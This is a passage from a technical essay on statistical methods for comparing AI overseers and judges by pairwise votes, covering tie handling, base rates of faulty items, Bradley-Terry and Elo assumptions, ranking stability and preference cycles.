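An experimenter who has the individual votes can do better by ignoring the concordant items. If *v* is A's win rate on the discordant items alone, premise 2 gives

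gap = D × (2*v* − 1)

In the original example, A won 120 of the 180 discordant items, so *v* is two thirds and the gap is 0.18 × 1/3, or 6 percentage points. The raters' votes on the other 820 items don't affect this result. A study would therefore be far more informative if it asked each overseer for a plain verdict and reported the win rate separately for items where the verdicts differ, instead of reporting only one overall win rate.

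The method still relies heavily on premise 2. Each discordant item is one that a competent overseer got wrong, so these items are probably harder than average for raters too. One way to find out how far to trust the raters is to check their choices on items with known answers.

### How the share of faulty items changes accuracy

Premise 4 fails if the test items differ from the ones that matter. The overseer with the higher win rate can then be the less accurate one on the items that matter, even if raters always side with the correct overseer on discordant items and split evenly on the rest.

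Overseer A flags 90% of faulty items (its sensitivity) but also 20% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate). Overseer B is more cautious and flags 60% and 5%. A therefore gains 30 points on the faulty items and loses 15 on the sound ones:

gap = (share faulty × 30 points) − (share sound × 15 points)

| Share of items that are faulty | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Win rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
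| 100% | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| 50% | 85% | 77.5% | 53.75% |
| One third | 83.3% | 83.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 81% | 91.5% | 44.75% |

Each overseer is the same in every row. A is more accurate than B only when more than a third of the items are faulty. A would therefore easily win a test made up entirely of programs with known bugs, like those in the CriticGPT study. But if only a tenth of the programs in real use were faulty, B would be more accurate by 10.5 points.

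A might still be the better choice. On 1,000 items of which 100 are faulty, A misses 10 faults and raises 180 false alarms, while B misses 40 faults and raises 45 false alarms. A therefore catches 30 more faults but raises 135 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing a fault is more than 4.5 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, so even a perfect estimate of the accuracy gap wouldn't be enough to choose between A and B.

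The same reversal occurs with real AI judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that Meta tested on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the acceptable responses. The other caught 57% and passed 92%, and had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%. At these rates, the first judge would be more accurate on any set in which more than about 27% of responses broke the rules.

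Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on the two kinds of item, for comparing how often different models break the rules. It doesn't change with the share of violations, and the first judge scores 81% to the second's 75%. On average, the difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by the gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. If one model breaks the rules 10 percentage points more often than another, this average is 6.1 points for the first judge and 4.9 for the second.

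Balanced accuracy is a sensible default for that purpose, but it equals ordinary accuracy on a set where half the items are faulty. An overseer that will mostly see sound work may need a different weighting.

The mix of right and wrong answers particularly affects some judges because they lean towards one verdict. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked 11 AI models, all now old, to decide whether answers to questions in 21 sets were correct. On average, every model overstated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. Most judged right answers more accurately than wrong ones. The researchers concluded that the mix of right and wrong answers affected the results more than whether the judge could answer the questions itself.

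Correcting for the mix requires knowing the share of faulty items in real use, which is often unknown. Chen and colleagues derive bounds that can help. If a checker flags a share *f* of all items, flags at least a share *p* of the faulty ones, and passes at least a share *q* of the sound ones, then the share of items that are faulty lies between (*f* + *q* − 1)/*q* and *f*/*p*, with a lower limit below 0 replaced by 0 and an upper limit above 1 replaced by 1.

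For example, a company might have a checker that flags 30% of its programs. If earlier tests show that the checker catches at least 80% of faulty programs and passes at least 90% of sound ones, between 22% and 37.5% of the programs are faulty. That range includes one third, the point at which A and B are equally accurate, so the company still couldn't tell which of them would be right more often on its own programs.

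### Items without one correct verdict

Premise 1 is the easiest to overlook because the definition of accuracy assumes it. Some programs and proofs are neither clearly sound nor clearly faulty. A reviewer could reasonably give either verdict on a function that fails on unlikely inputs, or on a proof that skips a step most readers can fill in.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) proposes a way to handle such cases in text labelling. Researchers calculate the result under every defensible labelling of the ambiguous texts and report the full range, instead of forcing a single label on each text.

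The same approach shows that a small accuracy gap can depend on which verdicts are counted as correct. In the example of 1,000 programs, A alone is right on 120 and B alone on 60, so A leads by 6 percentage points. But if 30 of the 120 could defensibly receive the opposite verdict, changing those verdicts would leave each overseer alone in being right on 90 programs, and the gap would be zero. Each change on an item where the overseers disagree moves the gap by two items, because one overseer loses a correct answer and the other gains one. Ambiguity on items where they agree doesn't affect the gap, because both are right or wrong together.

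In this example, doubt about 3% of the programs is enough to erase the whole difference. Experts can disagree much more often than that. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists independently assessed the same 908 criticisms and disagreed about whether 14.2% of them were correct. Some of those disagreements must have been mistakes by one of the scientists, but the figure doesn't separate these from criticisms that a competent reader could judge either way.

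## What a tie means and how it is counted

The formulas in the previous section give each overseer half a win when raters call a tie. They work if raters tie exactly on the items where both overseers are right or both are wrong. In practice, a rater may call a tie for any of four reasons:

- Both overseers reached the correct verdict.
- Both reached the wrong verdict.
- One overseer's work is better, but by too little for the rater to notice.
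- The rater can't judge the work, perhaps because the program is too hard to follow.

### Both right or both wrong

Suppose two overseers check 1,000 faulty programs. Overseer A alone catches the fault in 300, B alone catches it in 200, and raters call a tie on the other 500. If both caught the fault in 450 of the tied programs, A's accuracy is 75% and B's is 65%. If both caught it in only 50, A's accuracy is 35% and B's is 25%. The votes and the 10-point accuracy gap are the same in both cases, but a company that ran both overseers on every program would let through 50 faulty programs in the first case and 450 in the second.

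Raters can record part of this difference if the interface lets them. Arena, the website for comparing chat models, has one button for a tie and another for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that ties made up 18.7% of votes between May 2023 and August 2024, and "both are bad" another 17.0%. Among the same pairs of unchanged models, the "both are bad" share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties barely changed. The paper attributes the rise to users becoming harder to please, since changes in the prompts and the website didn't explain it. A "both are bad" vote therefore depends on the rater's standard as well as on the two answers.

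Many analyses nevertheless merge the two votes. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing AI agents, stores "both unacceptable" as a separate label but counts it as a tie in the ratings because the vote expresses no preference. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) also merges them when it tests ways of handling ties, and the merged votes make up between 27.5% and 38.0% of its records.

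Counting "both are bad" votes as ties can change a win rate even when the models stay the same. Suppose raters pick a winner in 70% of comparisons and choose the stronger model in two thirds of those. If each tie counts as half a win, that model's win rate is 61.7%. Now suppose raters' standards rise and the share of "both are bad" votes grows by 14 percentage points, roughly the increase on Arena during the first seven months of 2024. If those votes replace choices of a winner and the two-thirds split holds, the win rate falls to 59.3%.

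Another option is to give neither side any credit when raters call both bad. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two questions a US Supreme Court justice would more realistically ask a lawyer. Most of the questions came from AI simulators. The top simulator won 72 comparisons, lost 31 and tied 25, and the published figures imply that raters called both questions bad in another 24. Its reported win rate of 55.6% counts those 24 in the total but gives no credit for them. The rate would be 63.5% with half credit for them and 66.0% if they were left out. The paper also reports how often each simulator was in a "both bad" pair, which the win rate alone does not show and which ranged from 8.6% to 23.7%.

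### Ties that hide a difference

If a rater notices only differences of more than 10 points on some quality scale, critiques worth 80 and 73 points will tie, as will critiques worth 73 and 66, but the rater will prefer the 80-point critique to the 66-point one. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) treats this pattern as a contradiction in the judge's preferences. It is a contradiction if a tie means that two things are equal, but a consistent rater who misses small differences would produce it too.

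The scoring method can also create ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge that scored responses one at a time gave equal scores to 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When the judge compared the two responses directly, it called only 3.9% of the pairs ties, and the paper's measure of how well it chose between responses rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Most of the original ties therefore came from the coarse scale. Ties in the CriticGPT study also came from equal scores, but its raters saw the critiques side by side, which probably helped them separate close ones.

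Some researchers record a tie when a judge's verdict changes with the order of presentation. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written research ideas, this happened with 250 of 1,200 verdicts. Scoring all 250 as ties left the ranking of the four models unchanged. Counting them all as wins for the lower-ranked model in each pair reversed two of the six head-to-head results, including GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second calculation is useful because it shows which results could have changed if the judge had been able to decide.

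### Three rules for counting ties

Suppose overseer A has 300 wins, 500 ties and 200 losses against overseer B. The experimenter then adds 1,000 easy items on which both overseers are right and raters always call a tie.

| Rule | Calculation | Original 1,000 items | With 1,000 easy items added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wins count | wins ÷ all comparisons | 30% | 15% |
| A tie is half a win | (wins + ties/2) ÷ all comparisons | 55% | 52.5% |
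| Drop the ties | wins ÷ (wins + losses) | 60% | 60% |

Counting only wins makes A look like the loser, even though A beat B more often than it lost. B's win rate under the same rule is 20%, so the two rates don't add up to 100%.

The other two rules measure different things. Dropping ties gives A's share of the choices raters made, which easy items don't affect. Counting each tie as half a win gives a figure that also depends on how often raters made a choice rather than declaring a tie. Under the previous section's four premises, this figure gives the accuracy gap, which itself shrinks from 10 points to 5 when the easy items are added.

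If *t* is the share of ties and *v* is the win rate with ties dropped, the two are related by

half-win rate = 1/2 + (1 − *t*) × (*v* − 1/2)

A reader who knows the share of ties can therefore convert one figure into the other. The choice of rule also barely changes the strength of the evidence that raters prefer A. In the original 1,000 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 2.2 points for the 55% figure and 4.3 points for the 60% figure, so both are about four and a half standard errors above 50%.

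If ties are dropped and their number isn't reported, readers can't tell how large the accuracy gap is. The first row below is the earlier example of 1,000 programs, in which A alone was right on 120 and B alone on 60. The second row keeps that two-to-one ratio, but only 1% of its items have exactly one overseer who is right. In both rows, raters prefer the correct overseer on those items and call all the others ties.

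| Items on which exactly one overseer is right | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, ties as half-wins | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 67% | 53% | 6 points |
| 1% | 67% | 50.2% | 0.3 points |

On 10,000 programs, choosing A over B would prevent 600 wrong verdicts in the first case and about 33 in the second.

Another argument for dropping ties is that raters sometimes call a tie because they can't tell who is right. If they do this on half of the 120 and half of the 60 in the 1,000-program example, A has 60 wins, 30 losses and 910 ties. The half-win rate falls to 51.5%, which would imply a gap of 3 points instead of 6. With ties dropped, A's win rate is still 67%.

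This works only if raters give up equally often on both overseers' catches. Suppose A finds obscure faults, and raters call a tie on 90 of its 120 programs but on only 15 of B's 60. A has 30 wins and 45 losses. Its win rate is 40% with ties dropped and 49.3% with ties counted as half-wins, so the more accurate overseer loses under either rule. This would be an especially bad error when choosing an overseer, because people most need help with obscure faults.

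### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties. The original model gives each competitor a strength, π, and sets A's chance of beating B at π_A/(π_A + π_B). *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two best-known extensions, each of which adds one number, ν, that controls how common ties are.

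Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, has

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + νπ_B)

P(B wins) = π_B / (νπ_A + π_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)π_Aπ_B / [(π_A + νπ_B)(νπ_A + π_B)]

with ν at least 1. It assumes that ties come from the limits of a rater's perception. The rater sees the difference between the competitors with some random error, and calls a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold, ln ν.

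Davidson's model, from 1970, has

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

P(B wins) = π_B / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_Aπ_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

with ν at least 0. Davidson did not start from perception. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that he wanted the odds of a win against a loss to remain π_A to π_B, as in the original model, and the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, show that his model is equivalent to a decision in two steps. The rater first decides whether there is a winner, which is more likely when the strengths are far apart, and then chooses one as in the Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper's model can't be split this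 way, because the threshold affects both steps.

Both models can fit the 300 wins, 500 ties and 200 losses exactly, but they give different strengths. Davidson's model makes A 1.5 times as strong as B, so A would win 60% of the time if ties were impossible. Dropping the ties gives the same figure. Rao and Kupper's model makes A only 1.31 times as strong, or 57%. Adding the 1,000 easy ties leaves Davidson's figure at 60% and lowers Rao and Kupper's to 56%.

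With more than two competitors, one value of ν has to fit every pair, and ties then affect the strengths in Davidson's model too. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) reports that if every competitor meets every other equally often, the model ranks them as a league table would with two points for a win and one for a tie. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same ranking.

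In both models, ties are most likely between competitors of equal strength. Neither has a term for the item, so they can't represent a program easy enough for both a strong overseer and a weak one to get right. The basic versions also fit real votes poorly. Ameli and colleagues found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties on 1.37 million Arena comparisons, 20.4% of which were ties. Letting the tendency to tie vary by chatbot cut the errors by a factor of about a hundred.

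### Do draws show that competitors are equal?

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that a draw means equal ability. They used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of models that search the web and 30,000 of models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

Tang and colleagues ran four rating systems, including Elo and Bradley-Terry, through the votes in chronological order. Each system predicted the next result and then updated its ratings. Normally a draw moves the two ratings closer together. When the systems skipped the update after draws, the share of correct predictions rose by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the system, even though they still had to predict draws. For example, Elo's accuracy on the search data rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out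 the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain didn't come from using fewer votes.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were slightly less common only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the normal rate.

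This is good evidence against treating every draw as a sign of equal ability, although the gains in prediction were small. The rating systems could use a draw only to move two ratings together, but the second half of the study shows that draws also carry information about the items. If raters tie on nearly every program in a test, the programs are probably too easy or too hard to separate the overseers. An experimenter who looks at the tied programs can find out which, and may also find faults that both overseers missed.

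Other studies do find that draws are more common between similar competitors. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined pairs of Arena models with at least 200 non-tied votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% among those whose non-tied votes split 60–40 or more evenly. Lee measured closeness by the head-to-head result, while Tang and colleagues used overall ratings, which can miss a similarity between two particular models. Tang and colleagues probably also counted "both are bad" votes as draws, judging by how many draws there were, and those votes would weaken any link between draws and closeness.

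Similar answers can produce ties as well. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that different versions of the same model tied in 44% of Arena votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. When voters did choose between two versions, they favoured the better one more strongly than its score predicted. The size of this effect depended on how ties were treated. The log odds were 37% larger than predicted when ties were dropped and 19% larger when each tie counted as half a win. In a Davidson model, they were 21% larger when every tie counted and 43% larger when only plain ties did. A developer comparing a new version of an overseer with the old one likewise gets many ties and a result that depends on how they are counted.

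### Disagreement about whether to call a tie

Raters often disagree about whether there is a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had people compare 120 pairs of AI answers. They excluded one of the six annotators, who agreed less with the others, and found moderate agreement among the remaining five, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 63% of the cases where two annotators differed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, averaging 0.68 on a similar scale.

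The six AI judges in the study also varied, with their scores for single answers producing ties on 22% to 42% of the pairs, while the people tied on 23%. In a separate set of tests, the same judges were asked to choose one of two answers, with no mention of ties, and they returned a tie in 7 of 75,766 verdicts.

The number of ties therefore depends partly on raters' habits and on the form they fill in, and this directly affects half-win rates. Suppose two groups of raters both choose A 60% of the time when they pick a winner. If one group ties on 20% of items and the other on 60%, A's half-win rate is 58% with the first group and 54% with the second. A reader who sees both results without the tie counts could easily conclude that A did worse with the second group.

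## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

A study of ten overseers produces 45 pairwise win rates. Researchers usually reduce them to one score per overseer by fitting the Bradley-Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

### From votes to Elo scores

As noted in the discussion of ties, each overseer has a strength, π, and

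P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The odds that A wins are therefore π_A to π_B. If θ is the natural logarithm of π, the log odds are θ_A − θ_B.

To estimate the strengths, a computer searches for the values that make the actual votes most probable. If *w*_AB is the number of times A beat B, it maximises the log-likelihood

ln L = sum over all pairs of [*w*_AB ln P(A beats B) + *w*_BA ln P(B beats A)]

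When the model is fitted by maximum likelihood, each overseer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, explain that the win totals contain all the information the votes provide about the strengths under the model. Two sets of votes produce the same scores if they have the same win totals and each pair met equally often in both, even if the wins came against different opponents.

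The search can also fail, because an overseer that won every comparison would get an infinite strength, and two groups of overseers that were never compared with each other have no common scale. Software may return a ranking anyway. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes a language group in which the fit ranked four chat models, although no votes directly compared the models in one pair with those in the other.

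An Elo score is the same strength in different units, 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant.

| Elo lead | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The constant is arbitrary. Arena fixed it by giving one model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114. Adding 500 points to every score would leave every prediction the same, so only differences between scores mean anything. An overseer 200 points ahead of its rivals may still miss most faults. Scores from two separate studies aren't comparable unless the studies share some overseers. The "both are bad" votes that Chen and colleagues studied contain some information about absolute quality, but a Bradley-Terry score can't represent it.

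Elo's original method, still common in chess, updates the scores after each game instead of fitting all the results together, so the order of the games matters. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and a game can move a score by at most 32 points. If A beats B and then loses to B, it finishes 3 points behind. In the reverse order, it finishes 3 points ahead. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends maximising the likelihood over all the votes at once, which removes this dependence. Fitting the votes together is clearly better when the overseers stay the same throughout a study.

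### What has to be true of the votes

The model makes three assumptions:

- Each overseer has one strength, which applies to every item and every rater.
- Once the strengths are known, one vote tells us nothing about another.
- Log odds add up, so A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C.

Votes are often not independent, because several raters judge the same item. If a critique of one program contains an obvious blunder, all the raters will probably vote against it. Suppose ten raters judge each of 100 programs, and votes on the same program have a correlation of 0.3. The 1,000 votes then carry about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 270, independent ones, and a confidence interval that ignores this is about half as wide as it should be. Resampling whole items instead of single votes gives more accurate intervals. *DashArena* (2026), which ranks AI models on building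 data dashboards, resamples its 120 tasks in this way.

Adding log odds is the same as multiplying odds. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33. Their product is 3.5, so the model predicts that A beats C 77.8% of the time. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, predicts 78.2%. The choice between these two curves rarely matters. *DashArena* ranked eight models in the same order using Bradley-Terry, Thurstone-Mosteller and plain average win rates.

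Hamilton and colleagues collect many arguments for the Bradley-Terry form. One is that, of all the models that reproduce the overseers' win totals, it has the greatest entropy, which roughly means that it adds the least information beyond those totals. This makes Bradley-Terry a sensible default, but it doesn't show that raters behave as the model assumes.

### Two overseers, or flawless raters

With only two overseers, the Bradley-Terry model estimates one difference in strength from one win rate, so it fits any result exactly. CriticGPT's 63% win rate against human reviewers converts to a lead of 92 Elo points, whether the raters were careful experts or simply preferred longer critiques. In a study of two overseers, an Elo score therefore adds no evidence beyond the win rate.

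Studies with more overseers can reveal a misfit because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of strengths. A set of *n* competitors has *n* − 1 independent differences in strength but *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Three overseers have two differences and three win rates, which leaves one win rate to test the model. Ten overseers have nine differences and 45 win rates, which leaves 36 to test it.

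The model also assumes the wrong relationship between win rates for raters who respond only to accuracy. Under the four premises set out earlier, a win rate is 1/2 plus half the accuracy gap. Accuracy gaps add up, so the win rates' distances from 50% must add up too. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the accuracy gaps are 20 and 40 points. The gap between A and C is therefore 60 points, so A must beat C 80% of the time.

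| A over B | B over C | A over C with flawless raters | A over C in the Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 70% | 80% | 77.8% |
| 75% | 75% | 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | Impossible | 94.1% |

The two rules give nearly the same results for closely matched overseers and diverge as the leads grow. The last row is impossible with flawless raters because it requires two accuracy gaps of 60 points each, and A can't be 120 points more accurate than C. A study that found two such win rates would show, without an answer key, that at least one of the premises was false. The same win rates would be consistent with the Bradley-Terry model.

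Researchers can estimate the curve from the votes instead of fixing it in advance. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, estimates it along with the strengths, requiring only that a larger lead never lowers the predicted win rate. This method could find the straight line that flawless raters would produce. It improved some predictions in simulations and on football, baseball and tennis results. However, estimating a flexible curve well requires many pairs, and most studies of overseers have few.

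### How mixing items breaks the model

Pooled votes can fail to fit the model even when the votes on each type of item fit it. Suppose half the programs in a test are hard. On these, overseer A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, so the model implies that A beats C 98.8% of the time. The other half are so easy that all three overseers get them right and raters choose at random.

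| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programs | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
| Easy programs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All programs together | 70% | 70% | 74.4% |
| Model fitted to A–B and B–C only | 70% | 70% | 84.5% |
| Model fitted to all three pairs | 65.7% | 65.7% | 78.6% |

The model predicts that A beats C much more often than A beats B. But A already beats C on almost every hard program, and the easy programs keep its overall win rate against C below 75%. Fitting the model to all three pairs only spreads the error across them, so the model understates two of the win rates and overstates the third.

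The scores also depend on the mix of programs. A's lead over B is 382 Elo points on the hard programs and 147 on the whole set, so the pooled score badly understates A's advantage for someone who needs an overseer for hard programs.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* found that Arena's voters agreed much more within a language than across languages. Pooling the votes made the models look closely matched, with some predicted win rates near 53%. Separate rankings for different groups of voters matched the votes considerably better than a single ranking did.

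Giving each competitor a single strength also works badly for near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues found that the log odds between versions of one chat model were 1.37 times as large as predicted, which turns a predicted win rate of 60% into 63.5%. The ratio fell to 1.26 for different sizes of model from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. They attribute this to near-copies differing in only a few details, which then decide the vote. A developer comparing a new version of an overseer with the old one should therefore use direct comparisons between the two, since scores based on other opponents may understate the difference.

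### Checking the fit

With three or more overseers, an experimenter can set aside all the votes between A and C, fit the model to the rest, and compare the predicted win rate with the actual one. In the example above, the prediction is 84.5% and the result is 74.4%. With 400 votes for each pair, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so the misfit would be obvious. With 100 votes per pair, it is about 6 points, and the same misfit could easily be mistaken for chance.

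Another check is to fit the model to some of the votes from every pair and measure how well it predicts the rest. Huang, Sun and Yang did this for comparisons of 20 chat models in eight categories of task, and compared the model's predictions with those based on each pair's own win rate in the votes used for fitting. They also calculated three measures of how badly the model fitted those votes. With GPT-5 as the judge and no filtering of the data, at least two of the four checks raised a warning in two categories, and exactly one did in two more. Averaged over the categories, though, the model predicted the remaining votes very slightly better than the pairs' own win rates did.

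The Bradley-Terry model can predict well even when it is false, because it has few parameters to estimate. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the model on eight sets of results, including 1.49 million Arena votes on 129 chat models. They rejected it on all eight, yet ordinary Elo ratings predicted the next result better than each pair's past win rate on Arena and in four of the five other cases where they ran both methods. In tennis, for example, most pairs of players have met too few times for their past win rate to be a reliable predictor.

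The exception was the card game Hearthstone, with only 27 types of deck and about 4,600 games for each. Studies of overseers look more like Hearthstone than tennis, since they usually compare a handful of systems and collect hundreds of votes on each pair. They have little need for the model to predict win rates, and it would be better to publish the full table of pairwise results alongside any scores.

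Passing these checks shows that one scale can summarise the votes, but that scale could still be length rather than accuracy.

### How few votes can change the ranking

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another. Both were losses by the second-placed version, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually strong effect because a vote affects a score in proportion to the difference between the result and the Bradley-Terry model's prediction. A loss has almost twice the effect when the predicted chance of winning was 95% as when it was 50%.

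The result was very different for MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions whose answers experts judged. The researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the top-ranked model. They suggest that better questions and more expert raters explain the difference. That is plausible, but MT-bench also had only six models, and a leader with a larger margin is harder to overtake whatever the quality of the votes.

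In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) also tried reversing votes and adding new ones. Reversing three votes changed the leader in the same Arena data, but random changes barely affected the ranking. Making one model overtake another by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes on average, though often still well under 1% of the votes. Removing one well-connected model, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, changed the rank of 28 others, one by ten places.

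These worst cases, found by searching for the most damaging votes, mainly show that some leads are too small to matter. They don't mean that chance alone would often reorder a ranking by much. Experimenters should decide which votes to exclude before they see the scores, because someone who discards a few "careless" votes afterwards could change the winner, perhaps without intending to.

Rankings can be stable when competitors are further apart. *DashArena* drew 300 random samples, each with 100 of its 120 tasks, and every sample gave the same leader and the same top three.

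### Ranking with a model that is wrong in detail

The usual defence of Bradley-Terry scores is that they remain a useful summary even if the model is false. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the website, argues that its version of the scores stays statistically valid when the logistic curve is wrong or the win rates don't fit any single order. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines one such summary as the strengths whose differences are closest, in squared error, to the true log odds. These strengths exist whether or not the model holds.

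The defence is sound, but it covers less than readers may think. A valid confidence interval shows how precisely the votes determine the summary, but it doesn't guarantee that a 200-point lead means a 76% win rate between two particular competitors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, points out that the model infers results for pairs that never met from their results against others. Those inferences do require the model to be roughly right.

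The model's rankings are safer to rely on than its predicted win rates if every pair meets equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves that the fitted order then matches the order by total wins, and Tang, Wang and Jin prove a similar result for average win rates. This happens because the fit matches each overseer's predicted wins to its actual wins, and a higher-rated overseer always has more predicted wins when all overseers face the same schedule. In the mixed-items example, the model fitted to all three pairs gets every win rate wrong by about 4 points but still ranks A, B and C correctly.

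Uneven schedules remove this protection. Suppose a fourth overseer, D, does slightly worse than A against everyone. D beats B 69% of the time (A does so 70% of the time), beats C 73% of the time (A, 74.4%), and beats A 49% of the time. If the experimenter compares only A with C, D with B, and B with C, A's win rate puts it 185 Elo points above C. D is 139 points above B, which is 147 above C, so D comes out 286 points above C and 101 above A. The model therefore predicts that D would beat A 64% of the time, when the true figure is 49%. If the experimenter had compared every pair equally often, A would have finished first, and counting wins would have given the same ranking.

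## Cycles in preference and what they rule out

The Bradley-Terry model gives each overseer a single strength score, so it can't represent raters who prefer overseer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences like these form a cycle, and statisticians call them intransitive.

Win rates can also be inconsistent in a milder way that preserves the order. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. A still ranks first and C last, but A does worse against C than against B, even though B should be the harder opponent. These win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as both A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter and predicts from the first two rates that A beats C about 84.5% of the time.

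The milder form is much more common than a reversal. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a judging model called JEV compare every pair among 80 responses from a political science study. When JEV preferred one response to a second and the second to a third, it also preferred the first to the third in 98.4% of cases. Its preferences met the strong condition in only 80.2% of them.

A cycle can occur at three levels:

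- One rater compares three critiques of the same program, two at a time, and makes choices that go round in a circle.
- A majority of raters has a cycle although no single rater does. If three raters rank the critics A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.
- The win rates pooled over all items and raters form a cycle.

Cycles on individual programs can also disappear when results are pooled. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A on half the programs, and all three preferences are reversed on the other half, every pooled win rate is 50%.

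### Three critics and three criteria

Raters can produce a cycle without being careless or changing their minds. Suppose they compare three critics on three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious faults caught | A | B | C |
| False claims avoided | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

Each rater chooses the critic that is better on more criteria. A beats B on faults and clarity, B beats C on faults and false claims, and C beats A on false claims and clarity. C therefore beats A, even though C catches the fewest serious faults and A catches the most. If every rater follows this rule on every program, the winner of each pairing has a win rate of 100% in that pairing.

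The same thing happens if the raters split into thirds and each third cares about only one criterion, a different one for each, except that the win rates are 67%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the idea to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox.

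The raters' rule causes the cycle because it ignores margins. C beats A by two criteria to one whether A catches slightly more faults or three times as many. A rater who gave each critic a total score and chose the higher one could not produce a cycle. In the CriticGPT study, each rater gave an overall score to every critique of a program, so no single rater's preferences could form a cycle on one program, though the pooled preferences of several raters could.

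*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found similar cycles in benchmark results for AI models. It treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters choosing between pairs of models, and concluded that cycles are widespread when accuracy and efficiency are combined.

### What a cycle shows about accuracy

If A is right more often than B on a fixed set of items, and B more often than C, then A is right more often than C. A cycle in win rates on the same items therefore shows that something besides accuracy is affecting the raters' votes.

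It is even possible to calculate a minimum size for that influence. A's win rate against B can be written as

W(A, B) = 1/2 + gap(A, B)/2 + other(A, B)

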